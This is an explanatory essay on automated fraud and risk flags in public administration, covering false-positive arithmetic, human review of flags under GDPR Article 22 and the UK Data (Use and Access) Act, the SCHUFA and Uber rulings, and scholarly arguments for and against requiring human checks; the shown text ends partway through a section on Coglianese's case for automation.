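# Human checks on automated flags in public systems, and compensation for people wrongly flagged

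## How automated flags work and how they reach the wrong person

An automated flag is an output of software that marks a person for suspicion, investigation or a penalty. Tax agencies use flags to pick out returns that may be fraudulent, welfare agencies to find claimants they may have overpaid, and police forces to match faces in a crowd against a list of wanted people. The software may be a machine-learning model or a simple comparison of two databases. Some flags mark people who have done nothing wrong. These are false flags, which statisticians call false positives.

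Governments are adding more of these systems. US states that make too many errors in paying food stamps now face federal penalties, and Marketplace's *States are betting on AI to catch SNAP errors* (2026) reports that they are spending millions of dollars on untested AI to scan applications before benefits go out. In Britain, the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) announced in October 2026 that it had issued its first notice requiring banks to flag the accounts of benefit claimants who may no longer qualify (*Government unleashes £1.2 billion crackdown as part of anti-fraud drive*). The DWP is also testing a machine-learning model that selects claims for review, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews*.

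### From data to consequence

A flag starts with records about a person, such as a tax return, benefit claim, bank balance or photograph. The software then either matches records from different sources to find discrepancies, such as wages that appear in a tax file but not on a benefit claim, or scores how likely the person is to be a fraudster, based on patterns in past cases. In *Code and Consequences*, a law review article on fraud detection in welfare, Gilman (2026) classifies Michigan's unemployment insurance system as matching and the Dutch childcare benefit system as scoring.

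Both kinds need a threshold. The British bank checks use simple ones. Flanagan's *Can the DWP really check your bank account?* gives two that the department has disclosed: more than £16,000 in savings while claiming Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit, and an apparent stay abroad of more than four weeks while receiving Pension Credit. With a score, somebody has to choose the cut-off, and a lower one catches more fraud but also flags more innocent people.

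What happens after a flag varies widely. The US tax agency, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), used 76 filters in the 2025 filing season to detect returns filed in someone else's name, according to an audit by the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), *The IRS Continues to Improve the Detection and Prevention of Individual Identity Theft* (2026). When a return trips a filter, the IRS generally holds the refund and runs further data analysis. If that confirms the return, the IRS releases the money without contacting the taxpayer. Otherwise it sends a letter requiring the taxpayer to prove their identity online, by phone, by post or in person. Those who succeed get their refund within 13 days of doing so, on average, unless another check delays it. If a taxpayer cannot prove their identity, the IRS removes the return from processing and marks the account.

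The order of those steps matters. An adverse action is a measure taken against the flagged person, such as stopping a payment, raising a debt or making an arrest. Here it is a mild one, holding a refund, and it comes straight after the flag, before anyone has established whether the flag is right. In other systems the adverse action is a demand for repayment plus a penalty, and the final stage is an appeal, which the flagged person must start.

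### Three sources of false flags

Some false flags come from bad data. Gilman describes a commercial database that the US Social Security Administration began using in 2018 to look for undeclared property among poor, elderly and disabled recipients of income support. It matched people to property by first and last name alone, so anyone who shared a name with a landowner could lose their benefit. The risk was higher for Hispanic recipients, because about a quarter of the Hispanic population in the 2010 census shared 26 surnames. A government audit found false matches in 7 percent of the search results and accurate matches that affected eligibility in only 4.6 percent. Bad data also affects scoring systems. Rotterdam trained one on samples that were too small and included only people the city had already investigated, with honest mistakes labelled as signs of fraud.

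Other errors come from a bad rule applied to accurate data. Michigan's system spread a claimant's quarterly earnings evenly over the weeks of the quarter. Suppose a worker earns $6,500 in the first five weeks of a 13-week quarter, loses the job, and truthfully reports no earnings for the other eight. Averaging gives $500 for every week, so the eight truthful reports appear false. More accurate quarterly totals would not prevent this error.

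Gules-Guctas, in *How Do Algorithmic Decision‐Making Systems Used in Public Benefits Determinations Fail?*, studied 71 US court dockets and traced unlawful results to flawed data, problematic design choices or inherent limits of the systems. The first two are the faults just described. Even a system without faults can flag the wrong people because the cases it looks for are rare, and court files are a poorer guide to this remaining source of false flags.

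At the 2017 Champions League final in Cardiff, Welsh police scanned the faces of about 170,000 fans. Scientific American's *The paradoxical math of false alarms* reports that the software produced 2,470 flags, of which 2,297 were false. It wrongly flagged fewer than 2 percent of the crowd, but these false flags far outnumbered the 173 correct matches because hardly anyone in the crowd was on the watchlist.

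### The arithmetic of a rare target

In an invented example, a benefits agency screens 1,000,000 claims, of which 2 percent are wrong. That 2 percent is the base rate, the share of screened cases that are what the system is looking for. The software flags 90 percent of the wrong claims and 3 percent of the correct ones.

The software flags 18,000 of the 20,000 wrong claims and 29,400 of the 980,000 correct ones, for a total of 47,400 flags. Its precision, the share of flagged people whom it flagged correctly, is 18,000 divided by 47,400, or 38 percent, so most of the people flagged made a correct claim.

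In general, if *b* is the base rate, *c* the share of wrong claims caught and *f* the share of correct claims flagged, then

precision = *bc* / (*bc* + (1 − *b*)*f*).

The term (1 − *b*)*f* lowers precision most when *b* is small, because 1 − *b* is then close to one and even a modest *f* applies to nearly the whole population. The same software would have a precision of 77 percent at a base rate of 10 percent, but below 6 percent at a base rate of 0.2 percent. A vendor could truthfully say that the software gets 97 percent of claims right, although a program that never flagged anybody would get 98 percent right.

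A base rate of 2 percent is plausible. DWP put fraud and error at 3.2 percent for 2025–26, though that is a share of spending rather than of claims. The figure also combines fraud with mistakes on complicated forms. If a quarter of the wrong claims in the example were deliberate, only 4,500 of the 47,400 flags, fewer than one in ten, would fall on a fraudster. A flag can therefore justify checking a claim without justifying an accusation. DWP accepts this distinction for its bank checks, stating that a flag "does not indicate fraud or wrongdoing".

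Real systems fall in a similar range. In 2024 the IRS filters flagged 4.4 million of the 163.5 million returns filed, and 2.4 million of those flagged were legitimate. By late December the agency had confirmed identity theft in 185,000. That leaves roughly 1.8 million in neither group, so the share of flags that were correct was somewhere between about 4 and 45 percent. EDRi's *Mass surveillance of external travellers may go on, says EU’s highest court* cites the European Commission's own finding that five out of six people flagged by the automated screening of air passengers' booking data in the European Union were wrongly identified. According to a research group quoted by IBTimes UK, only 21 percent of existing Universal Credit reviews in Britain find a payment error.

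Officials can raise or lower these numbers. When the IRS widened its filters to take in a type of return it had partly excluded, selections in that group rose from 78,000 to 263,000 in a year, and the share that TIGTA found to be legitimate rose from 22 to 50 percent. By those figures, the returns not found legitimate roughly doubled, from about 61,000 to 131,000, while false flags rose almost eightfold, from about 17,000 to 131,000.

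### Where a person can step in

A human check is a review of a flag by a person who can reject it. Agencies can place one at three points, and the reviewer has different information at each.

When a reviewer checks a flag before anyone contacts the person, an innocent person can be cleared without even receiving a letter. But the reviewer has only the file, which may contain the same bad data that produced the flag. Evidence from a source independent of the system helps most, such as a date of birth or address to check a name match, or payslips to check an averaged income figure.

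Human review before adverse action can come after the agency has written to the person and heard the answer. Britain has promised human review for its bank checks. A DWP factsheet states that a human "will always be involved" in any later decision that may affect an award. *BBW and JUSTICE Briefing PAFER Consideration of Lords Amendments* (2025), by Big Brother Watch and JUSTICE, describes a House of Lords amendment to the legislation that required a person in any decision to begin an intrusive investigation, as well as in any decision to amend a benefit. How much these safeguards protect claimants depends on what counts as a decision. The Child Poverty Action Group (CPAG), a British charity, notes that the department's ordinary procedures after a flag can include suspending payment as well as changing entitlement. Suspension may be what harms a claimant with no savings, so human review only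 at the final ruling may come too late to prevent that harm.

The remaining option is to check a flag only when someone appeals. In Michigan from 2013 to 2015, the software imposed the penalty and the claimant had thirty days to contest it. This option costs the agency least, because it reviews only the cases of people who complain. People who never open the letter, or who cannot bring themselves to fill in the form, get no check. If one in ten of the 29,400 people with false flags in the example appealed, and all won, 26,460 would still be penalized.

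Verfassungsblog (2023), a blog on constitutional law, reports that the Court of Justice of the European Union found a "fairly substantial number" of false positives in the passenger screening. In the court's view, the system's appropriateness therefore essentially depends on people properly verifying the results afterwards.

How much a check achieves depends on the reviewers. In the invented example, suppose they check every flag before any adverse action, clearing 80 percent of the false flags and wrongly clearing 10 percent of the true ones. That leaves 5,880 of the 29,400 false flags and 16,200 of the 18,000 true ones. Precision rises from 38 to 73 percent, and 23,520 people with correct claims avoid a penalty. The agency has to carry out 47,400 reviews. At half an hour each, that is 23,700 hours, or about fourteen people working full time for a year.

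The table sets that reviewer beside two worse ones.

| Reviewer | False flags cleared | True flags wrongly cleared | False flags left | True flags left | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 29,400 | 18,000 | 38% |
| Careful | 80% | 10% | 5,880 | 16,200 | 73% |
| Hurried | 20% | 10% | 23,520 | 16,200 | 41% |
| Tosses a coin | 50% | 50% | 14,700 | 9,000 | 38% |

The hurried reviewer does the same 47,400 reviews and barely changes the result. The coin-tosser clears half the innocent people but also half of the wrong claims, so the remaining flags are no more reliable than before. Review raises precision only when the reviewer clears false flags at a higher rate than true ones. The careful reviewer keeps 90 percent of true flags and 20 percent of false ones, which multiplies the odds that a flag is right by 4.5, from about 0.6:1 to about 2.8:1.

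The careful reviewer's mistake of clearing 1,800 true flags also does harm, because some frauds have a victim other than the treasury. When a thief's return gets through to a taxpayer's account, the IRS takes about 18 months to resolve the victim's case. The agency defends its identity checks by arguing that they are a lighter burden than going through that process.

### What a false flag can cost

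The harm often starts when an agency withholds a refund, stops a benefit, or takes back past payments from wages and future support. People also lose time to phone calls, forms and waiting. According to IRS figures, the agency suspended more than 13 million returns for further review in the 2025 filing season, which usually delayed the refund. Not all of those were fraud flags, but the delay still affected households that had counted on the money.

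A family short of a few weeks' income can fall behind on the rent or mortgage and lose its home. Lawyers call harm that follows from the first wrong "consequential loss". Gilman's account of Michigan includes foreclosures, bankruptcies, damaged credit records, strained marriages and suicide attempts. The harm to reputation could outlast the debt, because a finding of fraud turned up in background checks and made it hard to get work. Some innocent claimants also faced criminal charges, which put their liberty at risk. A wrong face match that ends in an arrest also threatens a person's liberty.

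The same kind of error can delay one person by a fortnight and leave another homeless, jobless or in custody, and the software cannot distinguish the two cases. A government that relies on flags therefore has to decide whether a person should check a flag before the state acts on it, and how to match compensation to the damage when the state has wrongly harmed someone.

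## The case for a human check before every action

The strictest position is that the state should take no adverse action on a flag until a person has reviewed it and agreed. Legal scholars in the United States have developed it most fully, because the Constitution bars government from taking anyone's liberty or property without "due process", meaning fair procedure. The idea predates the spread of machine learning through public agencies. According to CLPR's *‘Technological Due Process’*, an essay from an Indian legal research centre, the privacy scholar Paul Schwartz had already proposed that people affected by automated decisions should have rights to notice, access to information, a justification and an appeal.

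Defenders make four claims: the accuser should carry the burden of proof, a person can consider facts missing from the data, the state owes the people it accuses an explanation and a hearing, and someone must be answerable for the result. The claims about proof and missing facts are persuasive mainly because the software makes mistakes. The claims about explanation and answerability would hold, at least in part, even if the software were always right.

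### Proof and missing facts

In most legal disputes, whoever makes an accusation has to prove it. When an agency takes action against someone on a flag alone, that person has to disprove the accusation instead. In Michigan, claimants had to disprove fraud findings based on averaged earnings. The agency could have asked the employer for payroll records before it acted, but a claimant who lost the job two years earlier may have no records left.

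The usual standard of proof in a civil case is "more likely than not", or above 50 percent. A bare flag from the invented benefits agency in the previous section falls short of that, because the agency has 18,000 true flags and 29,400 false ones. To reach the standard, it needs further evidence that is at least 1.6 times as common among the wrong claims it has flagged as among the correct ones. To be 95 percent sure, it needs a ratio of about 31. A flag is weaker evidence of fraud, because only 4,500 of the 47,400 flags fall on a fraudster. Further evidence has to be 9.5 times as common among fraudsters as among the other people flagged just to bring the odds to even. Payroll records can easily supply ratios of that size, but checking the same averaged figure again adds almost no evidence.

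Taken alone, this is an argument for corroboration, and software could collect some of that, for example by requesting payroll records and comparing them with a claim. A person can also deal with facts that the system has no field for. If a claimant left a job off the form because a caseworker told her it did not count, the form is wrong, but she has not committed fraud. Fraud depends on intent, which a database seldom records.

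Citron (2008) distinguishes rules from standards in *Technological Due Process*, the law review article that gave this position its name. Software can apply a rule, such as an income limit. A standard, such as "good cause" for leaving a job, calls for judgment, and Citron argues that agencies should not automate decisions that depend on one. Programmers can also make mistakes when they turn rules into code. Citron's main example is Colorado's benefits system, which contained more than 900 incorrectly programmed rules and produced hundreds of thousands of mistaken decisions between 2004 and 2007. A caseworker who knows the regulations might notice when the software contradicts them.

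Better software weakens both arguments, though it still needs to improve a lot where the target is rare. The invented system would have to cut its false flags from 29,400 to about 180 to reach 99 percent precision while still catching 90 percent of wrong claims.

### Notice, reasons and a hearing

American law came closest to the strict position in *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970). The Supreme Court held that a welfare agency must offer a recipient a hearing before it ends the benefit, because an eligible person who loses it may have nothing to live on while waiting for a ruling. Six years later, in *Mathews v. Eldridge*, the court declined to extend that right to disability benefits and set out a test that courts still use. A judge weighs the importance of what the person stands to lose, the risk of error together with the likely value of an extra safeguard, and the cost to the government.

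Citron argues that this test suits automated systems badly because finding out how a system reaches its results has a high fixed cost, while the benefit of correcting it builds up over many cases. Suppose an audit of the code costs $500,000 and each person wrongly penalized loses $1,000. A judge who weighs the cost of the audit against one claimant's loss would refuse the audit. But across the 29,400 false flags in the invented example, the losses come to $29.4 million, and they keep growing until the code is corrected.

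At a hearing, the claimant also needs to know what to argue against. Calo and Citron (2021), in *The Automated Administrative State*, describe US benefit systems that cut or ended payments without explanation and kept no audit trail, a record of how the system reached its result. The claimant can then only insist that the computer is wrong. The person hearing the case may not be much help either, because of what Citron calls the "tendency to presume a computer system's infallibility". Researchers have since measured this tendency in experiments. They call it automation bias, the habit of accepting a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it.

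Citron, the best-known advocate of due process for automated decisions, does not think it enough to put a person at the end of the process. She proposes an "inquisitorial" model of quality control, in which the agency itself has to look for errors instead of leaving claimants to find them. The agency would test the code against the law, keep audit trails and teach hearing officers that the systems make mistakes. An officer who relied on the computer's result would have to explain that reliance in detail.

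Some of this would still matter if the software never erred. A woman who learns only that her benefit has stopped does not know whether to correct a form, look for work or expect the money back, and she cannot tell whether the decision was correct. Other parts are plainly about accuracy. In *The Scored Society*, Citron and Pasquale (2014) extend due process to scoring systems and argue that people should have a meaningful chance to challenge decisions based on scores that put them in the wrong category.

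An agency could meet the demand for reasons without a human check, by sending an automatically written explanation and waiting a month before acting. A hearing requires more, because someone must be able to consider an answer that the system's designers did not expect.

### Someone who answers for the decision

The argument for human checks that depends least on error rates is about why officials have power over claimants. Legislatures hand decisions to agencies because agency staff know their field and can adapt to new cases. Calo and Citron write that "automation abdicates the expertise and nimbleness that justify the administrative state". An agency that acts on a score its staff cannot explain loses that justification for its power, even if the score is right. Calo and Citron would still let agencies use modern tools, but would judge each tool by whether it strengthens or weakens the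 reasons for trusting the agency. An official who signs off on a result without understanding it would fail that test just as the software would.

Frank Pasquale takes a harder line in *Inalienable Due Process in an Age of AI* (2021). He opposes contracts and programmes that lead people to give up a human decision in exchange for something else, and argues that nobody should tempt vulnerable people into signing away basic rights, even if they would gain by a utilitarian calculation. On this view, people have a right to fair procedure whatever its results. Anyone who sees procedure mainly as a way of getting correct results will find this hard to accept, since a claimant with no money for the week's food may reasonably prefer an instant answer from a machine to a long wait for a human decision.

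In 1992, when explaining its draft of the EU's first data protection directive, the European Commission warned that a computer's result looks objective and beyond dispute, so the person making a decision may give it too much weight and give up responsibility for the decision. The directive's limit on purely automated decisions later became Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data.

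### What Article 22 forbids

Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Regulators interpret "solely" to mean without meaningful human involvement. Ending a benefit has a legal effect, and refusing a loan counts as similarly significant. A flag that only places a claim in an official's queue probably falls outside the article, while one that stops the payment automatically is much more likely to fall within it.

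The three exceptions are solely automated decisions that are necessary for a contract with the person, that the person has explicitly consented to, or that are authorised by EU or national law with suitable safeguards. For contracts and consent, the person keeps at least the right to obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision. Stricter conditions apply to sensitive data such as health records.

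Public bodies mostly rely on the wide exception for decisions authorised by law. The preamble to the GDPR lists monitoring fraud and tax evasion as a purpose for which countries may authorise automated decisions. A parliament can therefore lift Article 22's ban for the systems that produce most of the flags discussed here, provided it adds safeguards. Those safeguards may amount to a review after the decision for people who ask for one, so Article 22 falls well short of requiring a human check before every action.

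The GDPR does not cover police work. A separate directive on law enforcement forbids solely automated decisions that harm a suspect, again unless the law authorises them and guarantees at least a right to human intervention. The directive on air passengers' booking data is stricter. It requires a person to review every match individually and bars any decision with an adverse legal effect based only on the automated screening, with no exceptions. EU law thus comes very close to requiring a human check before every action in this field, where five out of six flags are wrong.

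### The SCHUFA ruling

Article 22 would be easy to avoid if the organisation that ran the software could say that someone else made the decision. SCHUFA, Germany's main credit information company, gave a bank a poor score for a loan applicant, known in the court papers as OQ, and the bank then refused the loan. OQ asked SCHUFA what data it held and how the score worked, and asked it to delete some entries. SCHUFA disclosed the score and the general method but kept the weighting of the factors secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

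The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) disagreed in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), its first interpretation of Article 22 (Verfassungsblog, *To Score Is to Decide*, 2023). According to the German court that had referred the case, banks refused the loan in almost all cases where the score was too low. The CJEU held that in such cases the score itself is an automated decision. Otherwise the law would have a gap, because the bank would be accountable for a decision whose workings it did not know, and the company that knew them would not be accountable. The test is whether the third party that receives the score "draws strongly" on it, according to the operative wording reproduced by the law firm Michalsons.

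Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* explains that the CJEU also treated Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which applies whether or not anyone invokes it. This protects people who never appeal, although the phrase "right not to be subject to" could suggest a right that people have to claim. The exceptions have limits too. Thomas Helbing's *CJEU, judgment of 7 December 2023, C-634/21, SCHUFA Holding (Scoring)* summarises the ruling as preventing national law from deciding in advance how to balance the interests at stake. The CJEU sent the case back to the administrative court in Wiesbaden to determine whether a German exemption for credit scoring met the conditions for an exception.

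The ruling was about private credit, but its reasoning fits a city that buys risk scores from a contractor and investigates or suspends whoever scores highest. Its reach depends on the phrase "draws strongly", for which the CJEU set no numerical threshold. In the earlier example, the hurried reviewer let 84 percent of all flags stand and the careful one 47 percent. The careful reviewer is clearly making decisions, but national courts now have to answer questions such as whether the hurried one merely carries out the software's decisions.

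In February 2025 the CJEU added to the duty to give reasons in a case about the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria. It held that a person affected by an automated decision is entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data, and that handing over a formula is not enough.

### Looser rules in Britain, and a proposal in Brussels

Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with four new articles, which took effect in February 2026. Organisations may now make significant decisions by solely automated means on almost any lawful basis, as long as they tell the person about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and obtain human intervention. The older, stricter approach still applies to decisions that use sensitive data.

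For British benefit claimants, this moves the guaranteed human check from before the decision to after it, and provides it only on request. The change is smaller than it looks, because the old law already let Parliament authorise automated decisions by public bodies. The stricter conditions also still apply to disability benefit claims, which contain health data, but not to claims that depend only on savings or earnings. DWP's assurance that a person will always be involved in decisions following a bank check matters more than it did, because the general law no longer makes this the default.

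The Act defines a solely automated decision as one with no meaningful human involvement, and requires organisations to consider how far profiling contributed to the result. It also lets ministers make regulations on what counts as meaningful, so a government could raise or lower the standard without a new Act of Parliament.

The EU is debating a smaller change. The Commission's Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital laws sent to the member states in November 2025, would turn Article 22 from a right not to be subject to automated decisions into a list of cases in which they are allowed. The three exceptions would remain, but a company could rely on the contract exception even if a person could have taken the same decision. Domínguez de Olazábal, a policy officer at the campaign group EDRi, objects in *The Digital Omnibus and EU data governance* (2026) that automation could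 become legally justified just because a company has built its business around it. Banks and online platforms would gain most from the new wording. A welfare agency would gain little because it already depends on an authorising law, although the rewording might reopen the question of whether Article 22 is a prohibition.

Member states have resisted the Commission's change. The first compromise draft in the Council, where national governments negotiate, deleted it, according to *Datenschutz-Reform*, a February 2026 report by the German news site netzpolitik.org. EDRi welcomed the deletion in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). In June the Council presidency listed the GDPR amendments remaining in its text, and none concerned automated decisions (Council of the EU, *Omnibus VII (Digital)*, 2026).

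The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026. The Society for Computers and Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules* likewise lists no change to Article 22. The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* reports that talks will begin once the European Parliament has a position. Members of the Parliament had by then proposed more than 1,000 amendments, according to the campaign site GDPR-OMNIBUS's *Data Privacy Ranking*. National leaders had asked for agreement by the end of 2026. In mid-November the proposal was still pending and the existing Article 22 remained in force.

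### What makes a check meaningful

Both the EU and the British rules depend on whether human involvement is meaningful, so an agency could try to escape them by having somebody click "approve". Under guidelines that European data protection regulators adopted in 2018, an organisation cannot avoid Article 22 by fabricating human involvement, and a person who routinely applies the software's result without any real influence on it does not count as human involvement. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. The EU's AI Act separately requires human oversight of the systems it classes as high-risk.

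An agency can easily give reviewers authority on paper, so the UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law, looks at what reviewers do. It expects them to weigh and interpret the software's recommendation, and to be able to go against it. One practical test is to count how often they go against it. If about 38 percent of a system's flags are known to be correct, a reviewer who has upheld all 10,000 flags is not checking whether they are correct.

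How much a competent reviewer can achieve depends on the evidence available to them. The ICO wants reviewers to consider additional factors as well as the system's input data. In Michigan, that would have meant weekly payroll records and the claimant's explanation. The reviewer also needs to know why the software flagged the case, which is difficult if the vendor treats the method as a trade secret.

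Agencies can save the most by shortening reviews. In the invented example, if each case took two minutes instead of half an hour, one person could do a year's reviews instead of fourteen people, and the agency could still report that a human had checked every flag. The Dutch data protection authority, which consulted on guidance about human intervention in 2025, cited time pressure as a reason such reviews fail. None of these regulators sets a minimum review time, and a single minimum would make little sense for both a name match and a disputed household.

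The guidance gives the least help on reviewer independence. The European guidelines do not list it as a condition. The ICO comes closest, advising organisations to give staff the incentives and support to override a system, as well as the authority. Reviewers have a reason to agree with the software if their manager tracks the money recovered, or if they must justify each flag they reject but not each one they uphold. Usually only a tribunal is fully independent, and it reviews the case after the adverse action.

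In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied these ideas to a flag for fraud. Uber's software had marked several drivers as suspected fraudsters, and the company closed their accounts. Uber told the court that a team of its staff had reviewed the cases. The court found that this involvement was little more than a symbolic act, and that the closures were therefore solely automated decisions under Article 22. The drivers had borne the burden of proof after the software flagged them, but the court placed it on Uber, which had not shown that its staff had any real influence on the outcome.

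Proving that a review was a sham requires information that only the organisation holds, such as what the reviewer looked at and for how long. Turki (2026), in *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover*, reports a trade union institute's criticism of the Digital Omnibus and notes that Uber drivers have defended themselves by using their GDPR right to see their own data. The Council's version of the Omnibus leaves Article 22 unchanged but amends the rules on when an organisation may refuse such requests as excessive.

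## The case against relying on a human check

Rules against sham reviews assume that an honest review would protect people, which some critics doubt. Some of them argue that the check gives false assurance, because officials and voters accept software they ought to reject when they expect a person to catch its mistakes. These critics want stricter limits on what agencies may automate. Others want looser limits, arguing that well-tested software often decides better than people do, so a general right to a human decision wastes money and adds errors.

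### False assurance

Ben Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, surveyed 41 laws, bills, guidelines and other documents that prescribe a role for people in overseeing government algorithms. Twenty restrict solely automated decisions, as Article 22 does. Fourteen emphasise that officials keep their discretion, and ten of those concern American tools that score criminal defendants or families reported for child neglect. Only seven require human involvement to be meaningful.

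According to Green, most research suggests that people cannot do the checking that human-review policies require, yet these policies still make faulty software look acceptable.

He argues that restrictions on solely automated decisions have little effect because a person already makes the final decision in most of the disputed public systems. The way officials use their discretion also undermines policies that rely on it. In several US jurisdictions, judges frequently overrode recommendations to release defendants before trial, which raised detention rates, and often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score.

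Green expects little more from rules that demand meaningful human involvement. Regulators want reviewers to be free to disagree with recommendations, but judges already have that freedom. In experiments that Green cites, explanations led people to trust recommendations more, even wrong ones, and training did not remove automation bias.

His argument also undermines judging human checks by how often reviewers overrule the software. The coin-tosser in the invented benefits agency would easily pass that test, but the remaining flags would be no more reliable. If an agency distrusts its software so much that it expects staff to reject many of the results, Green thinks the agency should improve the software or stop using it.

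He finds the most confused reasoning in *State v. Loomis* (2016). Wisconsin's Supreme Court let judges consult a score for the risk of reoffending in sentencing, as long as they kept their discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence, reasoning that the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. But a score that never changes a sentence is useless, and if it does change sentences, the court should have asked whether it was good enough to do so.

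This evidence applies to some flags better than others. Much of it concerns predictions, such as whether a defendant will reoffend, where reviewers cannot look up the answer and can only compare their own guess with the machine's. But a caseworker who doubts a flag about last year's earnings can ask for payslips. Green stresses an "irony of automation", in which agencies install software because it outperforms people and then ask the same people to supervise it. The irony is weaker when the reviewer has evidence that the software lacked. Green himself mentions an evaluation of a child-welfare screening tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff overrode many of the tool's errors.

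### The reviewer takes the blame

Defenders of human checks want someone to answer for each decision, but Green objects that the wrong person ends up answering. Agency leaders choose the software, its purpose and the time allowed for a review, while a caseworker with no say in these choices signs the decision. Green cites M. C. Elish's term for the caseworker's role, "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash.

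After Detroit police arrested a man because of a plainly wrong facial recognition match, the software's vendors and the police chief blamed the officers' investigation. The chief said on television that "it wasn't facial recognition that failed" and noted that the department had disciplined the detective and the commanding officer. The chief had also admitted that the system was wrong 96 percent of the time. Green accepts that the officers could have investigated more thoroughly, but holds the chief and the vendors more responsible because they put an unreliable tool into use.

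A human check also lets an agency present its software as reliable while avoiding responsibility for its results. Austria's employment service promoted an algorithm for sorting job seekers as objective and precise. When critics objected, it described the algorithm as only a "second opinion" that staff had to review.

### Approval before launch

Green proposes replacing human oversight as the main safeguard with what he calls institutional oversight, which has two stages. He does not want to remove people from decisions or ban all algorithms.

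Under Green's proposal, the agency must first justify the system in writing. Some uses would be prohibited however accurate the software is, and Green names facial recognition and predictive policing as candidates. For other uses, the agency must show how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is. Where a decision needs little discretion and rigorous tests support the algorithm, Green would rely mostly on the software, and he warns that too much human involvement could make the results worse. Where a decision needs a lot of discretion and the algorithm is untrustworthy, people should decide alone. In mixed cases, people decide by default, and the agency may add the algorithm only if research shows that it improves their decisions.

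Checking whether a claimant's earnings exceed a limit takes little discretion, but deciding whether the claimant meant to deceive the agency takes a lot. A benefits agency might therefore be able to justify using software to find discrepancies but not to find fraud.

If the agency plans to have people oversee the software, it must also produce evidence that they can do so. Green suggests laboratory experiments, first with members of the public, because such experiments are quick and cheap, and then with the staff who would do the job. The agency must also plan how to monitor its reviewers once the software is in use, for example by tracking whether they override it more often for one racial group than another.

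In the other stage, the agency publishes its report, and the public or an elected body must approve it before the system starts. Green's model for cities is a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires departments to hold a public meeting and get the city council's approval before using surveillance technology. State and federal agencies could invite comments on a proposed system and respond to them, as they already do with new regulations.

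This would probably have caught the problem with Michigan's unemployment system, since a trial on past claims with known weekly wages would have exposed the averaging rule. It offers less protection against changes made after approval. When the IRS widened the filters in an existing system, false flags in one group of returns rose almost eightfold. Green's monitoring plan might detect such a change, but he does not say that it would send the system back for a new vote. The approving body could set a maximum share of false flags and require new approval if the system exceeds it.

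Public approval also depends on who has influence. Green describes how 62 civil society organisations asked the EU to prohibit several uses of AI, but the European Commission's draft AI Act permitted most of them as "high-risk". Even a good system makes mistakes. With careful reviewers, the invented agency still penalizes 5,880 people who made correct claims, and a council's approval gives those people no way to put that right.

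### Huq's test of a right to a human decision

Aziz Huq takes the opposing side in *A Right to a Human Decision*. He asks whether anything justifies a general right like the one Article 22 suggests, and considers four possible grounds. He limits the question to decisions that the state makes in large numbers and with plenty of past data, which excludes most trials.

The most obvious argument against relying on a human check is that it may be less accurate. American courts promise people a process with an acceptable error rate, not a correct result, and Huq argues that software often makes fewer errors than people on tasks that both can do. In the invented example, the software wrongly flags 3 percent of correct claims. If caseworkers working alone wrongly flagged 5 percent, a right to a caseworker's decision would raise false flags from 29,400 to 49,000.

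Another argument for a human check is that the person affected has an interest in taking part and giving reasons. Huq doubts that taking part has much value for its own sake. A hurried official who judges a claimant's private life may humiliate them more than a machine would. Only a person can show mercy, but no one can claim it as a right.

Huq takes giving reasons more seriously because of Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman whom an automated background check wrongly marked as ineligible for housing assistance. The error came to light only when one conscientious official looked into it. But he argues that a rule that helps Taylor may harm more people than it helps. After the US Supreme Court made the federal sentencing guidelines, a simple scoring system, advisory in 2005, the gaps between judges' sentences almost doubled in some districts. Probation officers who overrode a risk assessment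 tool made its predictions less accurate.

Huq also does not think it would be enough to review only the cases of people who appeal. He expects wealth, education and social class to influence who appeals, and he expects some people with bad claims to appeal and win. When the law fixes in advance which facts count, new reasons often cannot change the result. When the software ignores a fact that counts, he would rather correct the software for everyone than fix one case at a time.

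Another argument for a human check is that the state should act only for reasons and should treat people as individuals. Huq answers that police officers and judges often act without stating reasons, and that designers build reasons into software when they choose its goals and data. Human officials also generalise about groups.

The last argument for a human check is its effect on society. A person in the process can slow the state down, guard against too much trust in machines, limit the power of those who own the data and let the law adapt to new cases. Huq accepts that these aims matter, but thinks a right that scattered individuals may or may not use is a poor way to pursue them. Regular audits, for example, would guard more dependably against too much trust in machines.

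He suggests a "right to a well-calibrated machine decision" instead. At a minimum, the system must not rely on flawed training data and must meet its industry's usual performance standards. He leaves the details for later work. Someone like Taylor would have to prove that the system that classified her was defective, which is harder than proving that it was wrong about her.

Huq's argument fits fraud flags badly because his evidence on overrides comes from sentencing and predictions of reoffending, and he himself distinguishes predictions from findings about the past that assign responsibility. Suppose a laptop's screen is blue nine-tenths of the time. Someone who knows only this would bet that it was blue at noon whatever it showed then, unlike someone who looked. If an agency penalizes people because they resemble fraudsters, an honest claimant who fits the pattern gains nothing from being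 honest, so the penalty does not deter. Huq replies that deterrence is the state's concern rather than the claimant's, and that designers can give software individual evidence too. But a person accused of fraud has an interest in evidence about what they did, and Huq's reasons for trusting software to predict do not show that it can establish guilt.

### Automation as good administration

Cary Coglianese, an American scholar of administrative law, makes a more hopeful case for automation. Much of administrative law exists to keep officials from acting on whim, laziness or bribes, and software that applies the same goals to everyone could do this better than supervising thousands of staff. A 2011 study of one Social Security office found that some judges granted fewer than 10 percent of disability claims and others more than 90 percent, so a claimant's result there may have depended heavily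 on which judge heard the case.

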